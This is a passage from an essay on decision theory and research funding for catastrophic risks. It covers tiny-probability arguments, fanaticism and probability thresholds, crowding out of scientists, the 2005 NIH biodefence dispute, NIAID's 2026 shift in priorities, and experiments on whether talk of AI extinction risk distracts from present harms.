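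Kosonen calculates what a donor with $10,000 could achieve. For AI, she uses a deliberately low 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and assumes that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. She makes similar assumptions for pandemics that cause extinction and for asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. The table adds the chance that one researcher prevents a catastrophe, assuming that ten years of a researcher's work costs $5 million and that effects are proportional to spending.

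| | AI | Pandemics | Large asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe happens this century | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 15 billion |
| Cost of the whole programme | $1 billion | $250 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Programme makes the difference | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 300 billion |
| One researcher does, over ten years | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 70 trillion |
| A $10,000 donation does | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

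The spending assumptions are guesses, so any of these figures could be wrong by a large factor. But in every column the individual's chance is thousands or millions of times smaller than the chance of the catastrophe.

### Voting and safety rules

Most people think some actions are worth taking even though they are very unlikely to make a difference, such as voting. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Nate Silver and the economist Aaron Edlin estimated that one vote had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 American presidential election. If the better candidate's policies were worth $100 to each of 300 million people, a vote would have an expected value of $500. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, says it is difficult to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream long-termist projects without also undermining the case for voting,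 wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors.

Safety regulators routinely rely on small probabilities. Suppose a rule adds a $2 part to each of 10 million cars and prevents three deaths. At $10 million per life, the benefit is $30 million and the cost is $20 million, so the rule is worthwhile. Yet the chance that any particular part saves a life is 1 in 3.3 million. If every car owner ignored chances that small and refused to buy the part, three more people would die.

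The comparison has limits. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that people who wear seatbelts and helmets aren't being fanatical, but treats a seatbelt as a way to reduce a larger overall risk. The post denies that such habits justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large benefit. Someone who wears a seatbelt also gives up almost nothing, whereas a researcher who leaves hospital safety in the earlier example gives up the chance to prevent 40 deaths.

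Car accidents are also separate events. A regulator who expects to prevent three deaths can be about 95% sure of preventing at least one. The 1,000 researchers all work on the same catastrophe. Considering them together raises the relevant probability from one in a million to 1 in 1,000, but still leaves a 99.9% chance that they make no difference. A society would have to fund many such programmes to get close to the regulator's odds. With 1,000 independent ones, it would have a 63% chance of preventing at least one catastrophe.

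For a government, the programme is still the better unit, because the government decides on all of it and smaller units can make any work look pointless. A researcher with a one-in-a-million chance over ten years, or about 20,000 working hours, has a 1 in 20 billion chance in any one hour, but that is not a reason to stop working. Someone choosing a career decides only for themselves, so the one-in-a-million chance does describe what they can change. They can reasonably compare it with the good they would do elsewhere, but would need a further argument to treat it as zero.

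### Why the mugger is hard to refuse on principle

Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than any guaranteed good, provided the outcome is good enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives the example of a donor with $2,000. The donor can either buy bed nets, which would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or pay for speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible, so it has the higher expected value. Wilkinson admits that choosing the research seems absurd, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

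The best-known argument for fanaticism doesn't assume that we should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell it as a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of winning it by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, so you will almost certainly get no extra life.

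The argument has four steps:

1. A large enough increase in a prize can make up for some slight fall in its probability.
2. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
3. A long enough series of slight falls can take a probability from certainty to any level above zero. At a thousandth each time, about 13,800 swaps lead to one in a million.
4. So some enormous prize at that tiny probability is better than the original sure thing.

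Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first or the second step. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject the first step timid, and think timidity is less plausible than it looks. They describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose we change it so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but one win in 100 saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. We can repeat the change, each time saving ten times as many people in the usual case and one fewer in the rare case. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, although every change seemed to improve it.

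Wilkinson concedes that some people will not mind rejecting the first step, so he adds other arguments. One is that if saving one life for certain is better than some gamble, then saving a million for certain should be better than the same gamble with every prize a million times larger. A theory that sets an upper limit on value breaks this rule. Suppose saving a billion lives achieves 63% of the maximum value and saving two billion achieves 86%, with each further life adding slightly less. A 60% chance of saving two million people is then better than saving one million for certain, but a 60% chance of saving two billion is worse than saving one billion for certain. Many people may accept that reversal, but Wilkinson thinks it has no justification if every life matters equally. He also argues that theories which avoid both fanaticism and this reversal must sometimes treat an imperceptible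 fall in probability as at least as bad as losing almost the entire prize.

Another argument against a ceiling on value is that it makes decisions depend on events nobody can affect. If enormous amounts of good have already happened in distant galaxies, the world may be so close to the ceiling that ending extreme poverty for hundreds of millions of people would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt instead of distant galaxies. On such a theory, a ministry might need to know how well ancient Egyptians lived before deciding how many virologists to hire.

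Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) concludes that the general principles behind two arguments for fanaticism, one by Beckstead and Thomas and one by Wilkinson, conflict with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles support it. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended his premises against Russell. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer permissivism, a middle position on which neither the long shot nor the sure thing has to be better. Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is only a tool, and that people can put it aside when it leads to paradox.

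Schwitzgebel's reply is attractive to a funder but incomplete, because he doesn't say how large the stakes must be before the tool fails. A ceiling on value at least gives a definite answer. If no outcome can be worth more than 10 trillion lives, the fourth risk in the earlier example has an expected toll of at most a thousandth of a life, and the 1,000 researchers go back to the other three risks. Such a high ceiling hardly affects the value of preventing a billion deaths. But its level is arbitrary, and Kosonen objects that any ceiling makes it better to save some very large number of people for certain than to save any larger number with a probability of almost one.

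### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

Other philosophers would leave the prize unchanged and treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714. Kosonen lists several suggested thresholds. The French naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore a chance that small. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, less than the chance of 50 tails in a row, and thinks other people may choose differently within reason.

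Monton argues for ignoring such probabilities partly because we live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles because wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-quadrillion bets to do so. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force for decisions about a person's own life. He finds it weaker in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and their long shots may average out even if one person's don't. This reply is less convincing for a single catastrophe, because there is only one outcome however many people work on it.

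The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that any decision rule has to allow a margin of error, because people can't calculate with unlimited precision. He reasons that since everyone agrees we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the new rule would need its own margin of error, and so would the next one, until we could ignore everything. Smith prefers a threshold that can vary from one decision to another, and such a threshold is compatible with fanaticism.

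The choice of threshold and the choice of unit together determine how many people a programme gets. Take the 1,000 researchers who would lower a 5% risk by 0.1 percentage points, and suppose that a government ignores any chance below its threshold:

| Threshold | Hired if assessed one by one | Hired if assessed in teams of ten | Hired if assessed as one programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
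| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under Condorcet's threshold, the government would reject every applicant who came alone but hire all of them if they applied in teams, even though the risk and the research would be the same. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) argues that theories that ignore improbable possibilities cannot avoid depending on how we divide the possibilities up.

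A catastrophe can also be divided into narrower events, each improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen's example is an asteroid that causes extinction between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over ten years, the chance of the event is about 1 in 73,000 on any given day, which is above Condorcet's threshold, but about 1 in 1.75 million in any given hour, which is below it. A government that considered the risk hour by hour would ignore all of it. Stefánsson describes a similar problem with regulators who ignore trivial risks. If each of 1,000 chemicals gives people a one-in-a-million chance of dying, a regulator who assesses them separately may approve them all and expose everyone to a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

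A group can also fail because everyone in it applies this threshold. In another of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose a million crews each have a 1 in 200,000 chance. If they all fire, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. But if each crew uses Condorcet's threshold and firing has some small downside, nobody fires. Kosonen's solution is for people to consider what they could achieve together. The crews would then fire, but this also removes the objection to the 1,000 researchers, who have a 1 in 1,000 chance as a group. It also raises the question of how large the group may be. By Pascal's own estimate, if 10 quadrillion people each paid a different mugger, at least one mugger would probably keep his promise.

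Ignoring small probabilities can lead to choosing a plan that is worse in one case and better in none. Kosonen describes two space programmes that might extend humanity's life from one billion years to two or five billion. The first offers a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second is identical except that, in a case with a 1% probability, it gives two billion years instead of five. If we ignore probabilities of 2% or less, we ignore the chance of five billion years in both programmes. That leaves a 3% chance of two billion years in the first and a 4% chance in the second, so the rule favours the second programme even though it is worse.

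One attempt to repair the rule, tail discounting, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end, so dividing an outcome into smaller pieces makes no difference. Kosonen points out that extinction in the near future is probably not an extreme outcome, because the future has a fair chance of being better than extinction and a fair chance of containing enough suffering to be worse. Someone who uses tail discounting would therefore still count even a very small risk of extinction. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including this one, either leads back to verdicts like the fanatic's or produces circular preferences.

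### Doubt about the estimate

All these rules take the probability as given, but in practice a one-in-a-million figure for a researcher's effect comes from a chain of guesses. One can refuse Pascal's mugger simply by doubting his numbers.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally, even when they are unbiased. An estimate is evidence, and we should combine it with what we already believed, giving less weight to whichever is less precise. Suppose a funder's experience suggests that doubling the staff on a problem usually removes 0.1% of it, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. An analyst then estimates that doubling the staff on pandemics would remove 1% of the risk, with a standard error of 0.3 points. If both follow a normal distribution, the best combined estimate is

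(0.1/0.1² + 1/0.3²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.3²) = 0.19%

In the earlier example, a figure of 1% justified about 3,600 researchers. With 0.19%, the right number is about 680. If the standard error is one point instead of 0.3, the number falls to about 390.

Under this method, a more extravagant claim can justify fewer researchers. If the analyst's estimate were 10% with a standard error of ten points, the funder should hire about 360 people, slightly fewer than for an estimate of 1% with an error of one point. A mugger therefore gains nothing by raising his offer if the uncertainty grows along with it. However, this result depends on a prior that treats very large effects as almost impossible. A few programmes, such as the eradication of smallpox, have achieved far more than average, and a prior that allows for them would leave more weight on a high estimate. Experience with ordinary research may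 also be a poor guide to work on a catastrophe that has never happened.

Estimates are even less reliable when a funder has used them to choose between projects. Suppose ten risks each have 100 researchers, and one more researcher on any of them would prevent 40 deaths, the same as in hospital safety, so no field should grow. If the estimates are unbiased but have a standard error of 20 deaths, the highest of the ten will average about 71. A funder who believed it would expand that field from 100 researchers to about 177 on the logarithmic curve, and would gain nothing by it. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The remedy is again to move each estimate towards the value expected for a typical project, and to move less precise estimates further.

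Doubt can also increase the number of researchers. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg considered arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely, such as the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the Earth. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

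Suppose a risk is one in a million over the next decade if an argument is correct, but the argument has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. If 3,600 researchers are right for a 1% risk, as in the earlier example, this risk justifies 36 researchers instead of none.

Some of them should start by checking the argument. If they reduce the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.1%, the total risk falls to about 1.1 in 100,000, and four people are enough. Even 36 may be too many, because if the argument is wrong, researchers may not understand the danger well enough to reduce it. The same doubt matters less for a large estimate, and usually lowers it. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 10% but has a 50% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The combined figure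 is about 5%, so the right number of researchers is roughly half what it was.

The direction of a very small effect is also open to doubt. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing the mugger should make the deaths more likely instead of less. If a researcher has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in 10 billion chance of causing one, the net effect is only 1 in 100 billion, and a small error in either figure could make it negative. A programme with a well-understood way of reducing a 5% risk is less exposed to this problem than one that depends on a chain of improbable events.

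### Which risks the objection reaches

The objection is strongest when a whole programme is very unlikely to make a difference, or when its value depends on a future that is itself very unlikely. It doesn't apply to the 1,000 researchers who would cut a 5% risk to 4.9%, or to Shulman and Thornley's package, which they expect to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points and which passes a cost-benefit test that counts only present lives. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is above all three thresholds in the table.

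Kosonen's more cautious figures for AI are borderline, because a programme with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success passes Condorcet's threshold but fails Buffon's. She also calculates how many future people there would have to be for a $10,000 donation to do more good than spending the money on bed nets, which would save about 2.5 lives: 25 billion for AI, 125 trillion for pandemics and 83,000 trillion for large asteroids. If we ignore space settlement and digital minds, and assume a steady population of 11 billion who each live for 80 years, humanity would need an expected future of about 265 years for AI, 900,000 years for pandemics and 600 million years for large asteroids.

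Someone who ignores improbable futures can therefore still accept the long-term case for work on AI, given Kosonen's assumptions, but would find the long-term case for work on large asteroids much harder to accept. Smaller asteroids are different because astronomers have measured how often they strike, and a defence would protect people alive today. Ignoring improbable futures could also weaken Bostrom's argument from 10¹⁶ future lives, which puts an enormous value on tiny reductions in risk.

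Disputes about engineered pandemics and AI are usually over whether the risk is closer to 5% or 0.5%, and how much of it research can remove. On the logarithmic curve, a funder who believes the lower figure should hire a tenth as many people. This is a disagreement about evidence, and settling it doesn't require a rule about tiny probabilities.

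## What other work is lost when researchers move

The examples so far have used an invented figure of 40 deaths prevented in hospital safety for W, the value of a researcher's next best work. Critics of spending on unlikely disasters think W is often high, because the same researchers could reduce harms that are certain to happen. In 2005 the Princeton microbiologist Bonnie Bassler made this objection to bioterrorism research. She said the anthrax attacks of 2001 had killed five people, while malaria, cholera and other infections kill thousands or millions every year. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reported her remarks.

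Death tolls alone can't settle how many researchers a catastrophic risk should receive. *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007) reports that influenza was killing some 36,000 Americans a year. An attack that would kill a million Americans has the same expected annual toll if its probability is 3.6% a year, but an expected toll of only 1,000 if its probability is 0.1%. Although influenza is certain to kill people, one more influenza researcher might not prevent any of those deaths.

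### People, money and attention

A new programme can take people, money or attention from other work, and the losses can differ greatly in size. Suppose a charity spends $5 million to hire a hospital-safety researcher to work on a catastrophic risk for ten years. The researcher prevents 100 expected deaths, 60 more than in their old job. The charity should buy bed nets instead, because the same money could save 1,250 lives on Kosonen's figure of 2.5 lives saved for every $10,000. A government that will pay $10 million to prevent one death should hire the researcher, because it treats $5 million as the equivalent of preventing only half a death.

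Funding research on a risk takes money from other work only if it comes from a budget that would otherwise have paid for that work. Asteroid defence, for example, competes with other space missions for NASA's budget. But if a legislature votes extra money to address a new danger, existing programmes may lose nothing, and taxpayers bear the cost.

The work lost when researchers move is hard to trace because it may not be the work they used to do. If a researcher leaves a hospital to study the risk and the hospital hires someone almost as good, patients lose little, but the replacement has left a job somewhere else. That employer may hire a replacement too. The loss comes at the end of the chain, either in a post that stays empty or in the profession that a newcomer to research would otherwise have joined.

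Ministers, journalists and voters have limited attention. Diverting it to one risk matters if other problems then get less money or fewer people.

### When the supply of researchers can grow

Whether the chain ends with an empty post or a newcomer depends on how easily the profession can expand. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay increases the number of scientists by s% and leads other employers to cut d% of their posts. A new programme raises pay until newcomers and released staff have filled its own posts. If it is small compared with the profession, the share of its staff that other research loses is

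d / (s + d)

The table applies this to a programme that hires 1,000 people in a profession of 100,000, with d equal to 1.

| Growth in the number of scientists when pay rises 1% | Rise in pay | Newcomers | Lost to other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 500 | 500 |
| 3% | 0.25% | 750 | 250 |

If each researcher lost from other work would have prevented 40 deaths, the average loss per recruit is 40 when other work loses one researcher for every recruit, 20 when it loses one for every two, and 10 when it loses one for every four. This leaves aside what the newcomers would have done. In the earlier example of a 1% risk with logarithmic returns, a W of 40 justified about 3,600 researchers. A W of 20 would justify about 7,200, and a W of 10 about 14,400. The supply of scientists can matter as much as a fourfold error in the probability of the catastrophe. These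 figures probably overstate the losses, because employers who have to cut posts will usually drop the projects they value least.

When the supply of scientists is fixed, much of a research budget goes into higher pay. In the first row, all 100,000 scientists get the 1% pay rise. At an average salary of $100,000, this costs their employers $100 million a year, as much as the salaries of the 1,000 people the programme hired.

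Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, a regular survey of American households. Salaries make up most spending on research and development. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. This makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

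Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. In that case, a programme estimated to add 1,000 researchers would really add about 670 to 770. The higher pay also hurts firms that receive no federal money. A computer manufacturer, for example, has to pay more for its electrical engineers and may do less research as a result.

A field of 1,000 people is unlikely to change what physicists earn in general, but it could raise the pay of the few people who can do a particular job, such as vetting grants in AI safety. Scientists need years of training, although those from abroad can arrive sooner, so a programme that doubles in a year will take more people from other work than one that doubles in ten years. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, asked which side of the market for scientists and engineers a government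 should fund. For a catastrophic risk, fellowships for new students would do more to increase the supply of researchers, while grants for immediate research would do more to raise the pay of people who already have jobs.

### What it takes to move a scientist

Some researchers will not move even for much more money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues calls for applications on topics it chooses, with money set aside for them. Myers used software to score how closely each call matched each scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how that match and the money on offer affected whether the scientist applied. Across about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, scientists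 applied in only about 5 of every 10,000.

Similarity affected whether researchers applied much more than the money available did. A rise of one standard deviation in similarity increased the chance of applying by about 16 in 10,000, while the same rise in money increased it by less than 3 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

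According to an early version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to shift direction by one standard deviation. Myers illustrates the size of that shift with a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation further away is a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. Moving someone to a different catastrophic risk would presumably cost far more than this small a change.

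The earlier example assumed that the 1,000 researchers could move between risks at no cost. If moving raised the annual cost of each researcher from $500,000 to $1.5 million, a fixed budget would pay for only a third as many people, and it would often be better to leave them where they were. The result also suggests that money for anthrax will mostly attract people who already study bacteria, because scientists respond mainly to funding calls close to their own work. Other research on bacteria would therefore lose people first. Students who have not yet specialised would give up less by moving.

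Moving scientists may still be worthwhile at a high price, since part of the extra money pays for more research. In the published version, Myers also measured what the grants produced and found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive, possibly by enough to more than cover the additional cost. The 2018 abstract had described the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar.

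### The biodefence dispute

The best-documented dispute over crowding out began after someone sent anthrax spores through the American mail in autumn 2001. Civilian biodefence spending rose from $414 million that year to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the research money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that studies infections. NIAID's biodefence budget rose about fortyfold, from $42 million to $1,658 million.

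In early 2005, 758 microbiologists, including Altman and Bassler, signed *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* to protest to the NIH's director. All had received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology or helped to award them. According to Ross, they included a majority of the 1,143 scientists whom the NIH funded to study the basic biology of bacteria and fungi. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who organised the letter, called it a vote of no confidence.

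The letter compared grants made in 1996–2000 with those made from 2001 to January 2005. Grants that mentioned the main bioweapons agents rose from 33 to 497. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell by 27%, from 627 to 457, and those for the harmless microbes that scientists use as models fell by 41%, from 490 to 289. The signatories said this diverted funds from projects of high importance to public health. They asked the NIH to start new programmes in basic microbiology, to count basic microbiology as biodefence, and to have the same panels review both kinds of proposal.

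NIAID replied within weeks, in NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Its main point was that the money was new. The Bush administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research and would otherwise have given it to the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, added that those departments would have spent it without the NIH's scientists and its usual grant review. NIAID published these figures:

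| Year | Biodefence budget | Other budget | Biodefence grants | Other grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $33 million | $1,744 million | 82 | 3,168 |
| 2001 | $42 million | $1,999 million | 95 | 3,242 |
| 2003 | $1,162 million | $2,445 million | 491 | 3,478 |
| 2004 | $1,600 million | $2,542 million | 741 | 3,376 |
| 2005 (estimate) | $1,658 million | $2,646 million | 887 | 3,280 |

NIAID also found faults in the letter's method. The signatories had counted grants from four review panels, but by 2004, 30 panels handled proposals on bacterial physiology. They had searched grant abstracts for disease names, and "plague" appears in many abstracts of projects that don't study plague. Their second period was eight months shorter than the first.

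The second period was shorter than the first. If the NIH awarded grants at an even rate, a second period as long as the first would have had about 527 grants for other disease-causing microbes and 333 for model microbes. The declines would then be 16% instead of 27% for other disease-causing microbes and 32% instead of 41% for model microbes, so the difference in length explains only part of them.

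The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (2005) records that a *Washington Post* editorial accused the microbiologists of not understanding what security officials were saying about al-Qaeda. Then 77 NIH scientists wrote a second letter complaining that basic research was being neglected. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that, unlike the first group, they avoided blaming biodefence. The NIH's director agreed to meet both groups. Two years later, Ebright told Ross that nothing substantial had changed.

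### What would have happened without the biodefence money

NIAID has the better case on money. Its budget for work other than biodefence grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, while the NIH's budget outside biodefence grew by 50%, which suggests that Congress didn't fund biodefence at the expense of the institute's other work. These figures don't show where the $1.5 billion would otherwise have gone. The only evidence on that is the word of NIAID, which received the money, although it is hard to believe that Congress would have responded to an anthrax attack by voting the same sum for research on model microbes.

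The microbiologists have a better case about researchers leaving other fields. Between 2001 and 2005, NIAID added 792 biodefence grants but only 38 others, and the number of other grants fell by nearly 6% after 2003. NIAID blamed the fall on the rising cost of each grant while its budget was flattening. That is probably right, because budget growth across the NIH had slowed from 15% in 2001 to under 2% in 2005. But when asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, NIAID did not deny it, and answered that these researchers were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease and that new fields always attract scientists from older ones.

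NIAID also did not fully answer the complaint about basic bacteriology. It showed that grants in bacterial physiology rose across all panels combined, but linked the rise to new biodefence money. A bacteriologist who switched from a harmless microbe to anthrax could have kept a grant in bacterial physiology, and the signatories would still have been right that fewer people were studying the harmless microbe.

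The evidence therefore suggests that without the programme, other microbiology would have had about the same amount of money and somewhat more of the available scientists. How many more is unknown, because neither side counted the people who moved. Counting grants doesn't give the number, since one scientist may hold several grants and one grant may employ several scientists.

The country could have spent NIAID's new money on something else. At $10 million per life, spending $1.5 billion a year on biodefence research is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 150 expected deaths a year. Preventing another attack like the one in 2001 would fall far short of that, so the programme's value had to come from preventing much larger attacks or from progress against ordinary diseases.

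### NIAID's change of course in 2026

Two decades later, NIAID's priorities moved in the direction that the critics of biodefence had wanted, though its budget may not follow. On 30 January 2026, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya announced that the institute would turn away from HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness and concentrate on basic immunology and on infections that Americans have now. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reported in February that staff had since been told to delete the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. At the time, about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget went to work on biodefence and emerging infections.

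Bhattacharya and two NIAID officials, Jeffery Taubenberger and John Powers, had explained their reasons in the journal *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that the institute's work had not prevented the Covid-19 pandemic or spared Americans one of the highest rates of excess deaths in the developed world. Allergies and autoimmune diseases had also become more common. They wanted NIAID to address "the most impactful infectious diseases that Americans currently face", as quoted in CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Powers later said that "people preparedness" might be a better aim, because healthier people are less likely to become seriously ill.

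The argument from Covid-19 is weak as it stands, because a pandemic can kill many people even if earlier research prevented many more deaths. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs a centre on emerging infections at Boston University, says that NIAID's earlier basic research helped make it possible to develop Covid-19 vaccines in record time. She expects the change to leave Americans more vulnerable to viruses that spread from wildlife. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, calls the approach "full of hubris", because scientists already know which groups of viruses are most likely to cause pandemics. She adds that few other American agencies have the budget or infrastructure for this basic research.

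The change of priorities is hard to find in the administration's 2027 budget request, which would cut grants and contracts by about 32% in each of three research areas. According to NIAID's *Congressional Justification FY 2027*, funding for biodefence and emerging infections would fall from $1,946 million in 2025 to $1,325 million, for HIV from $1,556 million to $1,063 million, and for other infections and immunology from $1,773 million to $1,204 million. If Congress agreed, biodefence would keep the same share of a smaller total, and research on the diseases Americans have now would also lose money.

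This matters for the objection that biodefence researchers could be doing something more useful, because W is high only if the other job exists. The request would cut new and renewed research grants from 1,489 to 139, partly because NIAID would have to pay for each grant in full at the start. It would also cut trainees from 1,451 to 969, which would reduce the future supply of researchers for every disease. Congress may well refuse, since it approved $6.59 billion for 2026 after the administration asked for $4.17 billion.

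NIAID's leadership has changed more than its budget has. By May, eight of its ten most senior officials had lost their posts since January 2025, according to Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders*. In August, NIH's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) proposed abolishing the institute's Division of Clinical Research, partly to fit the "updated vision". GHTC, a coalition that supports global health research, warned about the possible effects and called for transparency. Powers, who was by then acting director, became director in November, according to NIH's *Dr. John H. Powers III to serve as director* (2026).

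Some of the biodefence work may continue elsewhere. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement*, made in September, the NIH will transfer funds to the department (formerly the Department of Defense), which will award contracts and grants for drugs, tests and protective equipment against pandemic influenza, emerging infections and other threats. In 2005 Fauci had defended NIAID's programme by arguing that other departments would otherwise spend the money.

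### Whether one danger distracts from another

Critics of talk about AI catastrophe worry more that it draws attention away from other problems than that it draws scientists away. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the essay *Big bang, low bar* describes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If such talk makes people care less about biased software or misinformation, a campaign for more AI safety researchers could do harm even if it took nobody from other work.

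*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people less concerned about its present harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

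The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

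One result partly supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. But in the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by a negligible 0.11 points. The lower rating is therefore more likely due to chance than to real distraction, though the experiments can't rule out a small effect.

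The experiments also measured concern in one sitting, shortly after people had read a few headlines, and nobody had to divide limited space or time between dangers. A person can rate two dangers as serious without lowering either rating, but a newspaper can't put both at the top of its front page, and a parliament that spends a day on one bill has a day less for another.

Psychologists have asked more broadly whether people have a "finite pool of worry" and so fear one danger less as they come to fear another more. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same British residents in 2019 and 2020 and found little sign that the Covid-19 pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Matthew Sisco, Elke Weber and colleagues also found little support for a finite pool of worry, but better support for a finite pool of attention, since people gave less attention to climate change when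 they gave more to Covid-19. If AI is similar, talk of extinction could take up newspaper space and ministers' time without making people less worried about present harms.

Talk of catastrophe may not win much support for work on catastrophic risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They found concern about AI rises when messages describe nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Someone who wants more researchers on AI safety might therefore do better to talk about both catastrophic risks and nearer harms.

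### Work that serves both aims

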